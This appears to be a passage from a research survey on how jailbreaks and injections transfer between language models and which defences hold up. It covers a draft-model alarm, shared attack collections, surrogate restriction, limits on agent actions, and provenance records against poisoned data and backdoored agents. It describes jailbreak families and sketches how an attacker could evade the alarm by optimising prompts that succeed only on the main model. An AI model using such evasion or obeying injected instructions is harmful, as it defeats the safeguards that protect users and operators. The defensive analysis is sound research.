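They tested this on jailbreaks made for three open models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, using draft models with 125 million and 135 million parameters. With the better draft model, the system missed 32.4% fewer jailbreaks on average than the same guard model reading only the prompt, and 17.4% fewer than the guard model reading the main model's full answer.

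The improvement depended heavily on the kind of attack. Misses fell by 57% for GCG's gibberish suffixes but by only 7.7% for AutoDAN, which writes more readable prompts. The guard model alone missed 28.4% of the jailbreaks that AutoDAN had made for Llama 3 70B, and a 7.7% cut would lower that to about 26%. The alarm therefore helps least against readable attacks, which usually transfer best to commercial models.

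The false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts was 2%, the same as for the guard model alone. But an appendix to the study gives a rate of about 5% at a setting that should cause fewer false alarms, so the true figure is uncertain. Even 2% is high for a busy service. If one request in 1,000 is a jailbreak, the system would wrongly block about 20 requests for each real attack.

The system adds little delay. It caught attacks in 0.4 to 1.4 seconds on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 seconds for the guard model reading only the prompt. Letting Llama 3 finish its answer to an AutoDAN prompt and then checking that answer took 101.6 seconds on the researchers' hardware.

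The alarm may not be detecting transfer in the strict sense. One of the draft models, OPT-125M, is a plain text predictor with no safety training to overcome, so it may respond harmfully to any prompt about a harmful subject. The alarm would still be useful for revealing a prompt's hidden subject, but it would fail on prompts the draft model can't understand, such as a request in a cipher that only a much more capable model can read.

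An attacker who expects the alarm could look for a prompt that works on the main model but not on the draft model. Cai and colleagues write this goal as minimising

−log *p*(harmful answer from the main model) + λ log *p*(harmful answer from the draft model)

where λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding the alarm. They argue that this is difficult because the two models split text into different tokens, but they didn't try it. Their argument applies to attacks that swap tokens using gradients. An attacker who writes readable prompts could simply try each one on a surrogate and on several tiny public models, and keep those that work only on the surrogate. All of this is possible without querying the target.

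### Sharing attacks and patching quickly

An open-loop attack can't change after the attacker has sent it, so a defender who has seen it once can recognise every copy. In the survey of real web pages, a few dozen templates accounted for nearly all the planted instructions, so a defender could detect most of them with a short list of those templates.

Luo and Han's results suggest that developers learn to stop well-known jailbreaks. Three famous prompts that ask the model to play an unrestricted character worked for at least 95% of harmful requests to Vicuna within five attempts. On GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, they worked for at most 1%, less often than plain requests did. Luo and Han think the likely reason is safety training against these characters. Disguising harmful requests as code still worked for 97% of them on GPT-4o and 24% on Claude Sonnet 4 within 36 attempts, so learning to refuse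 one family of jailbreaks doesn't protect against another.

A shared collection would therefore be most useful if it recorded methods as well as exact texts. If one developer reports that a forged tool call works, others can write hundreds of variants and train on them. Developers should also share attacks with rivals. After its contest, Gray Swan gave each developer the attacks that had worked on that developer's models. But the attacks that beat the most robust model often worked on the others too, so the other developers had even more reason to want them.

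Defences can transfer too. Helm and colleagues looked for defences that change only a model's input or context, such as safety instructions. A defence chosen for one model worked better on models that behaved similarly. Defences borrowed from the most similar model worked 4.1% better than those borrowed from a model by the same company, and defences developed on three representative models were enough to cover the 82 models. In an emergency, a few well-chosen tests might therefore produce a temporary fix for many products.

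Attackers can respond by rewording known attacks, which is how adaptive attacks got past detectors trained on known injections. They can also keep a new attack secret, then send it to thousands of agents at once before anyone reports it. A public collection of attacks also gives attackers a starting point, so whoever runs it has to decide who may read the newest entries.

### Limiting what attackers can rehearse on

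The most useful surrogate is a model closely related to the target, such as the public model that a company fine-tuned to make it. Across eight small open models, the best method in *One Leak Away* produced prompts that worked on both the public model and its fine-tuned versions 63% to 89% of the time on average. Extra safety training after fine-tuning lowered success by only 5 to 13 percentage points.

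A company could keep secret which public model it started from. This would help somewhat, but in the same study many prompts made on an unrelated model still worked more than 60% of the time. Because the company knows exactly which surrogate an attacker would choose, a better option is to attack that model first and train its own version on the results.

Developers of closed models could also avoid releasing small, similarly trained open models, and could stop customers from collecting answers in bulk to train imitations. Imitation seems to help attackers, since jailbreaks transferred better after researchers trained a surrogate on the target's harmless answers. But attackers don't always benefit from using an open model from the target's developer, as the forged conversations prepared on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B showed. If OpenAI hadn't released that model, attackers would have used another,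 and nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

Restricting open models would also hurt defenders. PubDef needs public models to train against, and the draft-model alarm needs small models that anyone can run. Much of what researchers know about transfer comes from open models, because they could inspect how those models work inside. People also use open models to keep private data on their own computers and to avoid depending on a few suppliers. The evidence on transfer is too weak to justify losing these benefits, though it does support caution about releasing a near-copy of a model that protects something valuable.

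### Relying less on the model's judgement

All the defences so far try to stop an attack from fooling the model. A system can also limit the damage when an attack succeeds. For example, once an agent has read an outside web page, it might need its user's approval to send email or run commands. A developer can also have one model plan the task from the user's request alone, while another model with no tools reads the untrusted text.

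These limits don't depend on whether models share weaknesses. If one message fools the model in all 1,000 companies that use it, but only 50 of their agents may email outsiders, at most 50 agents can leak documents by email. Progent's limits on tool calls held up even against attacks written to defeat them, but they also kept the agent from completing many ordinary tasks.

Rules about what an agent may do can't stop every attack. An attacker may change a detail in an action the agent is allowed to take, such as the amount on an invoice. If the output itself is the harm, as with a jailbroken chatbot or an automated moderator that approves a violent picture, there may be no later action to block.

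Poisoned training data needs a similar approach, because developers can't rely on filters to find it. A developer can record where each document came from, when it was collected and which models trained on it. If someone discovers a poisoned source, the developer can then remove it and identify the affected models. By storing a digital fingerprint of each page, the developer could also detect whether someone had taken over an expired web address and replaced the page's contents.

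Records are likely to help most when the poison comes from one publisher, as it probably would in a fully poisoned fine-tuning dataset. They help less when an attacker spreads a few hundred comments across unrelated websites. The developer should also record which model wrote any model-generated text, because a hidden bias is much easier to identify with a clean copy of that model.

Developers also need to audit the finished model, and ordinary tests aren't enough, since they didn't detect the backdoor in the poisoned command-line agents. If the trigger is a company's name in a file path, an auditor would have to run the agent in a copy of that company's file system to trigger the backdoor. Large customers could do this before giving an agent access to their computers. A trigger made of random characters would be much harder to find by trial and error.

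### Which defences need the attacker to stay blind?

The defences differ most in how much protection is left once the attacker can query the target:

| Defence | Against an open-loop attacker | If the attacker gets feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Models with different weaknesses | Strong in small image tests, weaker in later ones | Weak unless combined with other training |
| Training against public surrogates | Strong for small changes to images | Fails without limits on queries |
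| Draft-model alarm | Good against gibberish, poor against readable prompts | Untested, with a plausible way around it |
| Shared attacks and quick patches | Strong against copies, weak against new methods | Attackers can reword until something works |
| Fewer close surrogates | Some protection | Little, because the attacker can practise on the target |
| Limits on an agent's actions | Strong for the actions they cover | Much the same |
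| Records of data sources and audits | Useful if they reveal the source or the trigger | Attackers can rehearse on filters, but the audit comes later |

PubDef shows the difference most clearly. An attacker with 1,000 queries per image cut its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 96.1% to 8.8%, while a classifier with ordinary adversarial training was still 67.3% accurate. An attacker with the model's weights cut PubDef's accuracy to zero. Sitawarin and colleagues then added random noise to both classifiers' inputs, which makes the answers to queries less informative. Under the same query attack, PubDef was now 79.8% accurate and the other classifier 78.9%, and PubDef was still about four points more accurate on normal images. A defence that works only against open-loop attackers can therefore be worth having, as long as something else makes feedback scarce or unreliable.
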